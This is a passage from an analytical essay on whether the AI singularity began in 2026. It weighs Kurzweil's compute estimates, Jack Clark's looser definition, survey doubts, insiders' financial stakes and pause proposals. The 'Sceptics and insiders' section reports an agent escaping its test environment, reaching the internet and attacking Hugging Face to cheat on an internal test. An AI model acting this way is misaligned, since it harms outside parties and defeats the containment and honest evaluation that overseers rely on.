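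Kurzweil's singularity is much further away. For his date of 2045 to hold, the computers built each year must by then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. By his estimate of a brain's capacity, the AI chips that Epoch AI counted in 2025 equaled about 3.5 million brains, roughly one three-trillionth of what is needed. Kurzweil also expected people to merge with their machines, but only a few dozen have Neuralink implants.

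The claim that the singularity began in 2026 depends on Clark's looser definition. That definition fits mathematics well, because mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but have not yet worked out what they can learn from a 17-million-line proof. For science as a whole, "hard to keep up" is too weak a test. Researchers add more than a million papers a year to the biomedical literature, and no doctor could keep up with that even before AI.

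### Sceptics and insiders

Shortly before Altman and Musk made their July statements, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal test. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this did not amount to a singularity, because the AI had not set its own goals or shown that it could sustain itself. It was pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down.

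Jackson is right about the incident, but his criterion differs from Clark's. An AI could make science move ten times faster while pursuing only the goals people give it. His objection therefore counts against the idea that machines have escaped human control, but Clark did not claim that they had. 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026) reports that Clark considered AI still under human control.

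Surveys give a broader reason for doubt. According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found that about 80 per cent of each group it surveyed expected the world of late 2030 to differ little from the present one. This expectation contradicts the extreme scenario that Clark highlighted, but it is compatible with rapid progress in AI research, which could take several years to change daily life.

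The people announcing the singularity also have a lot of money at stake. Altman, Musk and Hassabis run AI companies, and Stripe processes payments for many others. Forbes put Clark's fortune at $15.5 billion in September, according to 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026). When Clark spoke in Bangkok, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion, and a forecast of enormous growth from AI could only help the sale. Amodei conceded in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI companies talking about the benefits of their products "can come off like propagandists".

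One reply is that these people know more than outsiders. The model behind OpenAI's 722 papers and the one that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture were both unreleased, so anyone who judged AI by public products alone was out of date. This is a good reason to take insiders seriously about what the next models will be able to do. But insider access gives them no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals, builders and regulators will use those abilities, and Clark's GDP forecast depends heavily on that.

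Another reply is that some of them also want to slow down. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* that Clark, on a panel the day before his lecture, compared AI development to "Formula 1 at night without maybe brakes". In September Anthropic had proposed that the leading companies agree on a way to pause together. According to Mossalgue, Clark said that Amodei had suggested a limit on AI's "ceiling of intelligence", and that there was only "a small number of years" to act.

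A pause could cost Anthropic a lot of money, so these proposals are evidence that Clark believes what he says. The evidence would be stronger from someone with nothing to gain, because warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and strict rules can be harder on smaller rivals. Even if Clark is sincere, he could be wrong about dates, as Good was in 1965.
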